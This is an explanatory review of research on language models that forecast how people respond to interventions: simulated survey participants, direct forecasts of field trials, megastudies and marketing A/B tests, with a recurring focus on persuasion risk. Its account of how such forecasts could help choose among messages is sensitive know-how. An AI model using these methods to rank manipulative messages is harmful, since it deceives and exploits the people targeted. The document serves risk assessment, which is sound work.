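# Language models that predict how people respond to interventions, and what this means for persuasion risk

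## Predicting an answer and predicting an effect

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to reply to written requests. Much of that text records what people think, want and do, so researchers have begun to use the models to forecast how people will respond to an intervention, such as a campaign message, a pharmacy reminder or a new policy. Some use the model as a simulated participant, asking it to answer as a described person would after seeing the message. Others ask for a direct forecast, in which the model is given a description of a planned study and predicts the result. Both methods are fast and cheap, and often neither needs any human data.

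Most people who use language models to predict responses to interventions want better experiments. A health agency with forty draft letters and the money to test five wants to know which five to test. But the same forecast would help someone choose among forty pieces of propaganda, which raises the question of how much predicting people helps someone steer them. A persuader needs to know what would change people's minds, and a model can be bad at predicting that even if it is good at predicting what they think now.

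### Experiments and treatment effects

A randomised experiment is the standard way to find out what an intervention does. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give one group the intervention, withhold it from another (the control group) and compare the outcomes. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so the control group shows what the treated people would have done without the intervention. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is the treatment effect.

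In autumn 2020, researchers working with Walmart's pharmacies randomly assigned nearly 700,000 patients to receive one of 22 text-message reminders about flu vaccination or no message, then counted vaccinations over the following three months. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) reports that all 22 reminders led to more vaccinations than no message, and that the most effective one told patients a vaccine was "waiting for you".

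Effects can be expressed in several units. Suppose that 30% of a control group get vaccinated, compared with 32% of people who received a text message. The effect is 2 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 7%. Percentage points don't help in comparing a vaccination campaign with a savings scheme, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the outcome ordinarily varies between people. On an attitude scale with an SD of 25 points, an effect of 2 points is 0.08 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome, the SD is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion who say yes. When *p* is 30%, the SD is 0.46, so the vaccination effect is about 0.04 SD. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) uses this method to put trials of very different policies on one scale.

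The spread used to scale a simulated effect should come from real people. Simulated participants tend to resemble one another too closely, a problem Madden (2025) traces through several earlier studies in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*. Dividing the effect by their smaller spread would make it look larger than it is.

Where the experiment takes place also matters. In a survey experiment, people read something and then answer questions, usually within minutes. A field experiment, like the Walmart trial, records what people do in ordinary life, where they may forget the message or never open it. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome. Duckworth and Milkman reserve the word for field experiments, but others use it more broadly. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*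 applies it both to a trial of 53 ways of getting 61,293 gym members to exercise and to an online study of 25 brief interventions against partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes, with 32,059 Americans. Megastudies suit research on forecasting because they compare many messages under the same conditions, which is also the comparison a persuader wants when choosing among drafts.

### Right answers, wrong effects

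In this invented example, people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and half of them first read a message in its favour. Two models forecast the average rating in each group.

| | Control group | Group that read the message | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Model A | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Model B | 60 | 63 | +3 |

Model A misses the two averages by only 1 and 2 points, which would be excellent for an opinion poll, but it predicts that the message has no effect. Model B predicts the effect exactly, even though its estimates are 10 points too high in both groups, which would be a very poor result for a poll.

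The error in the effect equals the error for the treated group minus the error for the control group. For Model B that is 10 − 10 = 0, and for Model A it is −2 − 1 = −3. Any error common to both groups cancels out. Since a single message often moves people by only a few points, an error that doesn't cancel can be as large as the effect itself, even if it would go unnoticed in a poll.

This happens with real models too. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested three small language models on a climate experiment across 62 countries. They found that the models predicted individual answers nearly as well as simple statistical methods, but the models' errors on the treatment effects were about twice as large as those of the statistical methods. As Model B illustrates, evidence that a model misjudges public opinion, say by making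 everyone too liberal, does not by itself show that it would misjudge a message's effect.

### The first simulations, 2022 and 2023

Research on simulated people began with predicting answers to survey questions. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the background details of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, into short first-person biographies. They gave these to GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and had it complete a sentence about how each person voted. They called the result a "silicon sample". For 2016, Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote was 43.2% in the silicon sample and 47.7% among the real respondents. For 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended, his share was 47.2% in the silicon sample and 41.2% among the real respondents.

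Simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.94 across the 2020 sample, but at only 0.02 among independents who leaned to neither party. GPT-3 could predict how committed partisans voted, as most people could from the same biographies, but it was close to guessing about the voters a campaign might most want to win over. No one in the silicon sample received a message, so the study did not measure a treatment effect. Even so, Argyle and colleagues warned that models that simulate groups this closely could help someone target them for misinformation, manipulation and fraud.

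A few months later the economist John Horton proposed treating language models as *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to the idealised *Homo economicus* of economic theory. The researcher gives the model preferences and a situation, then changes the situation and records how the reply changes. Comparing conditions in this way makes the method much closer to an experiment. In the current version of the work, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) imposed a minimum wage on a simulated employer, whose choices shifted towards more experienced applicants. A field experiment had found broadly the same effect with real employers. They still think such results need to be confirmed on people, and they recommend the method mainly for piloting.

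Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, re-ran classic experiments with samples of simulated participants. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 26 of 40 people followed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest voltage, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers a share of $10 and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Simulated players from the largest model tested rejected low offers about as often as people do, while smaller models' responses did not depend on the amount. On general-knowledge questions, newer models were unrealistically accurate, with most of their simulated people knowing the exact melting point of aluminium.

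Aher and colleagues suspected that experiments would be harder to simulate than surveys, because people's actions sometimes contradict what they say. They noted that the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the classic studies, so they wrote new variants of several to guard against the models repeating published results. A later, much larger test of whether models can predict effects used 70 survey experiments.

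Simulated answers remain unreliable. Smith's Pew Research Center study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Such near-unanimity could also distort a forecast of an effect, because if 97% of the simulated public already agrees with a proposal, a message can raise agreement by at most 3 points. Simulated answers also depend heavily on the prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a result in which adding a country's name raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages in a European survey from −0.03 to 0.52.

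### Three ways to score a forecast

The claim that a model "predicts treatment effects well" is unclear unless it specifies the measure. Correlation measures how closely higher forecasts go with higher effects, from 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, through 0 for none, to −1 for a perfectly reversed one. Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts with the right sign, which shows whether the forecaster can tell a message that works from one that backfires. The size of the error is the average distance between forecast and result across all messages. Some researchers square each distance before averaging so that large misses count for more.

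These measures can disagree badly. Suppose two forecasters predict the effects of four messages, in points. One ranks the messages correctly but predicts twice the actual effect for each. The other predicts the same effect for every message.

| | True effect | Doubled forecast | Flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Message 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Message 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
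| Message 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | none |
| Right direction | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average error | | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The flat forecast has the lowest average error, but it is useless for choosing a message. The doubled forecast always identifies the best message, although its average error is the same as that of the zero reference, which predicts that no message has any effect. Doubling an effect misses the true value by as much as predicting zero does. A forecaster who claims to know the size of effects has to beat the zero reference.

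So the right score depends on how the forecasts will be used. A campaign that only wants its strongest message can still use the doubled forecasts, because it will pick message 4 and gain 4 points. A risk assessor who takes the 8-point forecast at face value will overstate the danger by a factor of two. If the model doubles every effect, halving its forecasts corrects them, but finding out that it doubles them requires results from real people.

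Human forecasters can also be worse at predicting levels but better at ranking treatments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academics, and workers from an online platform, to predict how hard the platform's workers would work at a dull key-pressing task under 15 different kinds of motivation. The workers' forecasts had larger errors than the academics', but their average forecast ranked the 15 treatments better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.83. The workers had misjudged the general level of effort, but an error common to every treatment doesn't change the order, just as Model B's extra 10 points didn't change the effect.

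*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that people also overestimate effects on average, based on 53,298 forecasts across 100 research projects, although their pooled forecast is a good guide to the real results. Language models can make a similar mistake. In an experiment on how people rate the accuracy of news headlines, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that simulated participants could recover whether an effect existed and its direction, but not necessarily its size.

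Sampling noise in human experiments also makes forecasters look less accurate than they are. An experiment only estimates the true effect, because a different sample of participants would have given a slightly different figure. If this noise accounts for a quarter of the variation among the measured effects, even perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate with the measurements at only about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75). The adjusted correlation is the observed correlation divided by this maximum. Vivalt makes a similar correction to squared errors, subtracting from each the amount expected from noise in the human result alone. Even before this correction, the newest model in Vivalt's comparison had about half the squared error of the zero reference.

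### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. Manipulation deceives people, bypasses their reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Coercion is neither, because it removes people's options instead of changing their minds.

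The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is blurred. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) points out that philosophers have no agreed theory of manipulation. It gives the example of graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking, which on one account bypass rational judgement, though many people would hesitate to call them manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

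*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws a more workable distinction for judging risk, between process harm and outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm whenever someone attempts it, because it disregards the other person's capacity to decide. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change leaves the person worse off. A treatment effect is evidence only of success. An honest warning and a false one might each move opinion by 3 points, and the results would look identical. Somebody who ranks messages purely by predicted effect therefore can't tell when the top-ranked message works by misleading people, and may not care.

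An accurate forecast does not persuade anyone by itself. The persuader also needs candidate messages that differ in strength, a way to deliver the chosen one, and an audience that responds roughly as forecast. Before language models existed, persuaders relied on experience, focus groups and their own trials. The power that prediction adds is therefore how much further they can move people with the forecast than they would have with those methods alone.

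## Simulating a survey experiment with a language model

The test with 70 survey experiments is still the main evidence on whether simulated participants can predict how a message affects real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues first reported it in an August 2024 preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published an expanded version in *Nature* in July 2026, titled *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*. Both versions rely on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the results show what an old model could do.

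The published archive covers 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants, all in the United States. (The preprint had 476 effects and 105,165 participants.) According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), the experiments come from an initiative of the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which made it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards. Every sample was also nationally representative, which matters because results from a narrower group, such as psychology students, would be a poor check on a simulation of the whole adult population.

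### From a profile to a predicted effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a short article about flood damage would raise Americans' support for a carbon tax. In a real experiment, half of the participants would read the article, and then everyone would rate their support for the tax from 0 to 100. The simulation uses the same design but replaces the participants with a language model.

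The researcher starts with a set of profiles that together resemble the adult population. One profile might describe a 52-year-old woman with a high-school education and moderate political views. The prompt gives the model one profile, then the article as real participants would see it, then the survey question with its answer scale. The model replies as that person might, with a number on the scale, such as 64. For the control group, the prompt leaves out the article or replaces it with whatever the real control group read.

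After repeating this for many profiles, the researcher averages the answers in each condition and subtracts the control average from the treatment average to get the forecast. This differs from a direct forecast, in which the researcher asks the model how large the effect will be.

Unlike a survey of real people, a simulation can also have the same person answer both with and without having read the article, in separate sessions that share no memory. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, did this with profiles built from real respondents' earlier answers. Holding a detailed profile fixed in both conditions helps ensure that the two groups differ only in what they have read. If the profile is thin, an article about floods might lead the model to answer as somebody who lives near a river.

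The wording of the instructions affects the answers too, so the researcher runs the simulation with several wordings and averages the results. In the flood example, three wordings might give these averages:

| Wording | Control group | Read the article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 66 | 8 |
| B | 63 | 67 | 4 |
| C | 55 | 64 | 9 |
| Average | 58.7 | 65.7 | 7 |

Wording B alone would have given a forecast of 4 points, and wording C alone 9. Averaging reduces the errors specific to each wording but not the errors they share. If a single wording typically misses by 4 points, and half of the squared error is common to all wordings, averaging 16 wordings reduces the typical miss to 2.9 points, and adding more can't reduce it below 2.8. Adding simulated participants has the same limit, because it makes the forecast more stable but not more accurate.

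Using only the wording that produces the most lifelike answers, instead of averaging across wordings, can make the estimated treatment effect less accurate. In their climate experiment, Li and Ji chose between prompts by how well the simulated answers matched those of real people in the control group. The prompt with the best match included examples of similar respondents' answers, but it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that asked the models to reason from a person's values to their actions reduced the error in eight of nine combinations. It did not consistently make individual answers more realistic, so a researcher choosing prompts by realism would probably have rejected it.

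### Accuracy across the archive

In the preprint, the forecasts and the measured effects correlated at 0.85. Shao and colleagues reanalysed the predictions released with the published article and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons where the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found high correlations with prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the ability is not limited to one company's product. They found that accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups.

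Hewitt and colleagues compared GPT-4 with members of the public, whose forecasts correlated with the results at 0.79 in the preprint. In *Nature*, Ashokkumar and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. This is a high standard, because pooling partly cancels individual mistakes and usually produces a forecast more accurate than most people's own.

But people with no special training scored 0.79, so much of what separates a large effect from a small one in these experiments must be fairly obvious from reading the materials. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 across this archive is therefore good evidence that it had learned ordinary judgement about what influences people, but much weaker evidence that it had any insight people lack.

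*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) also found that GPT-4 predicted results about as well as specialists. For one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was 0.07.

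Other collections of experiments have given weaker results. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison by Cui, Li and Zhou of 156 studies in psychology and management, which found a correlation of about 0.5. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

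Sample size and low variation help explain the second figure. A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and differences due to chance shrink as the sample grows. Researchers can make a simulated sample as large as they like, and simulated participants vary less than real people, so a trivial difference between two prompts can easily be significant. Significance in a simulated experiment is therefore almost no evidence that the effect exists in people.

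### Averaging model and human forecasts

Although GPT-4 and the crowd tied, Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* article, notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Some of their errors must therefore differ, because combining them would not help if they made the same mistakes.

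The gain from averaging depends on how strongly the forecasters' errors correlate. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error by 29%. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the cut is 13%, and if they are identical, there is no gain. In general, averaging two equally accurate forecasters multiplies the typical error by √((1 + *c*)/2), where *c* is the correlation between their errors.

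Averaging a human forecast with a GPT-4 forecast doesn't correct an error that both share. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people also tend to overestimate treatment effects, so the average will usually still be too high.

In a second study, Lippert and colleagues found that participants from a university subject pool made better forecasts when they could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4.

### Effects about twice too large

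GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. In the preprint, Hewitt and colleagues found a typical error of 10.9 percentage points, which fell to 5.3 when they multiplied every prediction by 0.56.

The invented example below shows how this works. It uses four messages from different experiments, with effects in points. The second message is the flood article, with its original forecast of 7 points.

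| | Forecast | Forecast × 0.56 | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Flood article | 7 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Message 3 | 10 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Message 4 | 14 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Average error | 4.3 | 1.1 | |

Before rescaling, these forecasts are barely better than the zero reference, which has an average error of 4.5. Afterwards they are about four times better. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts or their correlation with the actual effects. It corrects the model's general tendency to exaggerate by shrinking every forecast by the same factor, so it makes the forecast for message 1, which was already too small, slightly worse.

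Shao and colleagues estimated the multiplier for each study using only the other studies in the archive, because a multiplier will look good when tested on the same results it was fitted to. GPT-4's original predictions had a mean squared error only 10% lower than the zero reference, and rescaling raised this to 66%. So most of GPT-4's accuracy in predicting the size of effects, as opposed to their order, came from a correction that required dozens of experiments on real people.

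A researcher who skips the correction can waste a lot of money. Suppose an unscaled forecast is 0.2 SD and the true effect is 0.1 SD. A study needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, and about 1,600 to have the same chance of detecting 0.1 SD. With 400 per group, the researcher would miss the real effect more than two times in three, and might well conclude that a useful message had failed.

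Part of the exaggeration probably arises because the model answers with the whole article in its prompt, whereas real participants skim, get distracted or have already made up their minds. Similar errors also occur in studies outside this archive. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are far less reliable about its size.

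A researcher who can run a small human study can correct simulated effects more exactly than with a fixed multiplier. David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford, described the method, called prediction-powered inference, to Miller (2025) for *Social Science Moves In Silico*. The researcher first runs the same experiment on a modest number of people and on simulations of those people. If the people show an effect of 3 points and their simulations show an effect of 6, the simulations overestimate the effect by 3 points in this setting. If a much larger simulated sample then shows an effect of 7 points, the corrected estimate is 7 − 3 = 4 points.

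The correction works no matter how biased the model is, provided that the people in the pilot resemble the target population, but the pilot limits its precision. If the simulated answers track individual people closely, the gap between simulated and human answers is stable, and a small pilot can measure it well. Otherwise, the gap is nearly as noisy as the human data, and the simulation adds little. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest because human behaviour varies so much. They still prefer corrected simulation for confirming a result, and consider uncorrected simulation suitable only for exploration, such as deciding which study to run next.

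### Ranking rival interventions within one study

The archive's high correlation comes from comparing effects across very different experiments. A persuader choosing among forty drafts on one subject has a harder problem. In an invented example, three studies each test three messages, and the forecaster knows roughly how large the effects in each study will be but gets the order of the messages exactly backwards. The correlation across all nine messages can still be high if effect sizes differ enough between studies.

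| | Actual effects | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Study 2 | 9, 10, 11 | 11, 10, 9 |
| Study 3 | 19, 20, 21 | 21, 20, 19 |

Across all nine messages, the correlation is 0.98. Within each study it is −1, so anyone who used these forecasts to pick a message would choose the worst one every time. Real forecasters are unlikely to rank messages exactly backwards, but the example shows that the correlation across an archive can be high however well or badly a forecaster ranks the messages within each study.

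Across studies, a forecaster can do well by recognizing that people's views are easier to shift on a topic they barely have an opinion on than on abortion. Some treatments also raise an outcome while others lower it, and predicting the direction correctly is enough to produce much of the correlation between predicted and actual effects. Neither clue helps much in a typical megastudy, where every message addresses the same outcome and pushes in the same direction.

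Forecasts correlate less with true effects when those effects are similar to one another, even if the forecast errors are no larger. Suppose the forecasts typically miss the true effect by 3 points, whatever the study. If true effects have a standard deviation of 6 points across an archive, the correlation between forecasts and true effects will be about 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of only 1 point among the messages in a megastudy, it will be about 0.32. Sampling noise in the human results lowers the second correlation much more than the first. With 1 point of noise in each measured effect, the correlations fall to about 0.88 and 0.22.

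This is roughly the pattern in the megastudies. In the preprint, which covered nine megastudies and 346 effects, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.47 for survey megastudies and 0.27 for field megastudies. In the *Nature* version, which covers 15 megastudies and 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues again found lower correlations than in the main archive, but they were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. So the experts a campaign might otherwise consult also have trouble distinguishing between interventions with similar effects.

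A correlation of 0.47 is still useful. If it held among the messages in a single study, and if forecasts and measured effects both followed bell-shaped distributions, the forecaster would pick the better of two randomly chosen messages about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would be 59% at a correlation of 0.27 and 82% at 0.85.

The climate experiment that Li and Ji used is an example of this harder setting, because its 11 interventions all aimed to change the same beliefs, policy preferences and actions. Their three small models mispredicted the effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Much of the error came from the measure of action, and the models did better on beliefs and policy preferences. But errors of 9 points could easily put the 11 interventions in the wrong order.

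### Could the model have remembered the results?

If a study's results were in a model's training data, the model could reproduce them without being able to predict how people respond to messages. It would then fail on new messages, which are the only ones a campaign needs predictions for.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was recalling published results by looking separately at studies that were still unpublished and so could not have appeared in its training data. If recall explained the model's success, accuracy should have dropped sharply for these studies, but the correlation in the preprint was 0.90, slightly higher than for the archive as a whole. In *Nature*, Ashokkumar and colleagues also report that correlations remained high for studies not yet published or posted publicly at the model's training cut-off.

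GPT-4's correlation did not collapse on the unpublished studies, which suggests that it was not relying mainly on remembered results. The public's score of 0.79 supports this, since those forecasters did nearly as well and few of them are likely to have read the papers. The increase from 0.85 to 0.90 does not mean that GPT-4 forecasts better when it has no chance to remember. The unpublished studies are different studies, and if their effects are more spread out, the same skill will yield a higher correlation.

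Li and Ji ran a different kind of check, on weaker models. They rewrote three of the climate messages so that the persuasive content pointed the other way but the structure of the text stayed the same. A model that merely recognised a famous study would give much the same forecast as before. Reversing the content lowered the predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points for a message about the scientific consensus and by 2.4 points for one about changing social norms. The simulated beliefs therefore depended on what the messages said, but the predicted effects on action rose and fell with no consistent pattern.

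GPT-4 could still have drawn on a looser form of memory, because its training data included a great deal of earlier research on the ideas behind these experiments, such as framing, social norms and partisan cues. Forecasting a new result from similar old ones is a real and useful ability, but it only works when similar results exist. Bickley expects simulated respondents to be least reliable on emerging issues, fast-moving events and groups that are poorly represented online. We can be much less confident in a model's predictions about a message on a scandal that broke yesterday than in its predictions about another appeal to get vaccinated.

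### What has changed since GPT-4

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, so GPT-4's scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do. Lippert and colleagues found a gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which shows that a single generation can make such scores obsolete. For the same reason, a disappointing result from an old or small model is weak evidence about a new one.

Newer models have improved most clearly in predicting the size of effects. When Vivalt asked three much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, for direct forecasts of economic trials, the best multipliers for their predictions were between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4 in the preprint. A multiplier of 1 would mean that no correction was needed. Part of the improvement may come from the method, because a model asked directly for an effect can take into account that most effects are small, while a simulated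 participant can't.

Recent simulations don't always overestimate effects. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's 2026 model, to simulate two experiments that told people how many others shared their concern about climate change, and detected no overestimation. The simulated shift in people's beliefs about what others think was 0.065 SD, while the human shift was more than five times as large, at 0.351 SD. Multiplying that forecast by 0.56 would have made it less accurate. That multiplier was estimated for GPT-4 on one archive of American survey experiments, so anyone using another model has to estimate a new one.

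Researchers can also train a model for the task. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained open models on them. In studies the models had never seen, the strongest model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36% better. This is a gain in predicting answers, and Li and Ji found with their prompts that such a gain can come with worse predictions of effects.

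Hewitt and colleagues offer a public website that forecasts the effects of experiments on American adults. To limit costs, it runs on GPT-4o-mini rather than the model they tested in the paper, so the published accuracy may not apply to it. Bickley points out that companies can also alter or withdraw commercial models without notice, which may leave nobody able to repeat the original test.

Newer models are also harder to test. Hewitt told Miller that these models' training data include more of the recent studies, and that some of the models can search the web while answering. A high score on the 70 experiments would now mean much less than it did for GPT-4, because the results have been public for years. Researchers testing a current model may need to build an archive of experiments that have never been online.

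## Forecasting field trials and product tests

Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, tested direct forecasts by giving models the plans of economic studies and scoring their predictions against papers that came out later. The results were first released after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Many of these studies recorded what people did, such as whether they took their HIV medication. That matters for persuasion risk because a persuader often wants a vote, a donation or a purchase, and GPT-4's simulations had correlated at only 0.27 with the results of field megastudies.

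### From a study plan to a forecast

A model forecasting directly can use facts that no simulated participant would, such as how few people open a letter or how little similar programmes have achieved. Vivalt took study plans from two public registries where researchers preregister their work. Claude Opus 5 turned them into questions, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions for clarity and duplicates. Neither model had access to the finished papers. One question was by how many percentage points a group of pricing treatments would change a visitor's probability of buying something from a shop.

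This produced 14,103 questions. Vivalt could match 5,307 of them to a result in the papers and express 3,171 of those results in standard deviation units. Further checks removed results that weren't treatment effects and questions that differed too much from what the paper reported, leaving 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The matching checks didn't use the forecasts, so no question was kept because models had answered it well. But only about one question in ten remained, and these may be easier than the rest. Vivalt also favoured studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer.

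### How close the forecasts came

The models answered without web access. GPT-6 Astra's main test covered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD and its mean squared error was 0.021. The older models answered the same questions:

| Forecaster | Reported training cut-off | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
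| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Zero reference | | 0.040 |

Every model beat both simple benchmarks. The biggest improvement was from GPT-5.1 to the rest, and the differences among the other five are small.

Astra's root mean squared error is about 0.15 SD, nearly three times its median error, because a few papers with very large errors dominate the average. Part of the error also comes from noise in the human results. On the 538 questions where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's mean squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for the zero reference.

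An error of 0.053 SD is small for a teaching programme that raises test scores by 0.3 SD, but it is larger than the whole effect of a text message that raises vaccination from 30% to 32% (about 0.04 SD). Many persuasive messages have effects of that size, so a forecast that is good by Vivalt's standard can still leave a persuader unsure whether a message works at all.

A policymaker without a language model could also do better than guessing an effect of zero, by looking up earlier studies of the same intervention. Vivalt estimated how well this would work by taking an older collection of trials and predicting each study's result from the others on the same intervention and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. After rescaling to allow for the larger effects in the older trials, this method had a mean squared error of 0.035. Astra's error was lower, at 0.021, but with so few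 papers the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12), and the two errors come from different sets of studies.

For each question, the models also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, at 65%. Errors were generally larger where the range was wider, so the width gave some indication of which forecasts would be less accurate. Choosing the top tenth of interventions by the upper end of the range, instead of by the average forecast, would replace between 21% and 40% of the choices. Somebody who can test many ideas cheaply and keep only the best might prefer to choose by the upper end.

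Vivalt's results don't show how well models predict behaviour alone. The 36 papers include research on school phone bans and support for job seekers, but also survey experiments and studies that sent fictitious applications to employers and nursing homes. Many of the interventions give people money, teaching or software, so forecasting their effects is a different task from forecasting whether an argument will change someone's mind.

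### Could the results have leaked?

A paper's findings can become public before its release date, because researchers give talks, post slides and speak to journalists. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded any paper that had one. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none from the remaining papers but some from the excluded ones, so the question could detect at least some leaks.

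The older models' scores are further evidence against leakage. GPT-5.5's training ended about five months before the first of the 21 papers came out, yet its error was close to Astra's. GPT-5.1, whose training ended more than a year and a half before that paper, still beat the benchmarks. Results that became public just before Astra's cut-off therefore can't explain most of its accuracy. Vivalt also removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to about half the sample, and the models still did better than the average of the remaining papers.

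The plans for five of the studies Vivalt examined included useful pilot findings, and the plan for the nursing-home study gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in three kinds of response. Excluding papers with pilot findings cut Astra's sample from 862 questions to 251, but its mean squared error rose only to 0.023, compared with 0.044 for the zero reference. Astra could therefore forecast effects without pilot data, although the evidence for this comes from far fewer questions.

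Earlier work did less to rule out the possibility that models had memorized the results. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) took 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers on field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. For each, they asked GPT models to choose among the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. The best model, GPT-4o, chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

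GPT-4o was at least as accurate on papers from 2024, after its training cut-off, as on older ones. But economics papers often circulate as drafts for years before a journal publishes them, so many of those findings may have been in its training data. The test also covered only the direction of effects, and Chen and colleagues rewrote conclusions that gave a specific size. When they put each question to the model 20 times, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, and averaging the answers can't correct mistakes that consistent.

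### Predicting the result of a marketing test

Companies run many randomised experiments, usually called A/B tests, in which some customers see the current version of a page or advertisement and others see a new one. The two versions are often very similar, which makes these tests a good model of a persuader choosing among drafts.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero simulated 67 past marketing tests from a large shopping service. For each test, they created 1,000 simulated participants, each matching a real customer who had taken part, and asked whether that customer would click on each version. In their example, the current banner offers free shipping on orders of $25 or more, and the new one offers members 20% off today.

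The simulations correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of the tests, compared with 57% for always predicting that the new version would win. Even repeating the real experiment would give the same direction only 69% of the time, because the effects are so small that chance often decides which version comes out ahead.

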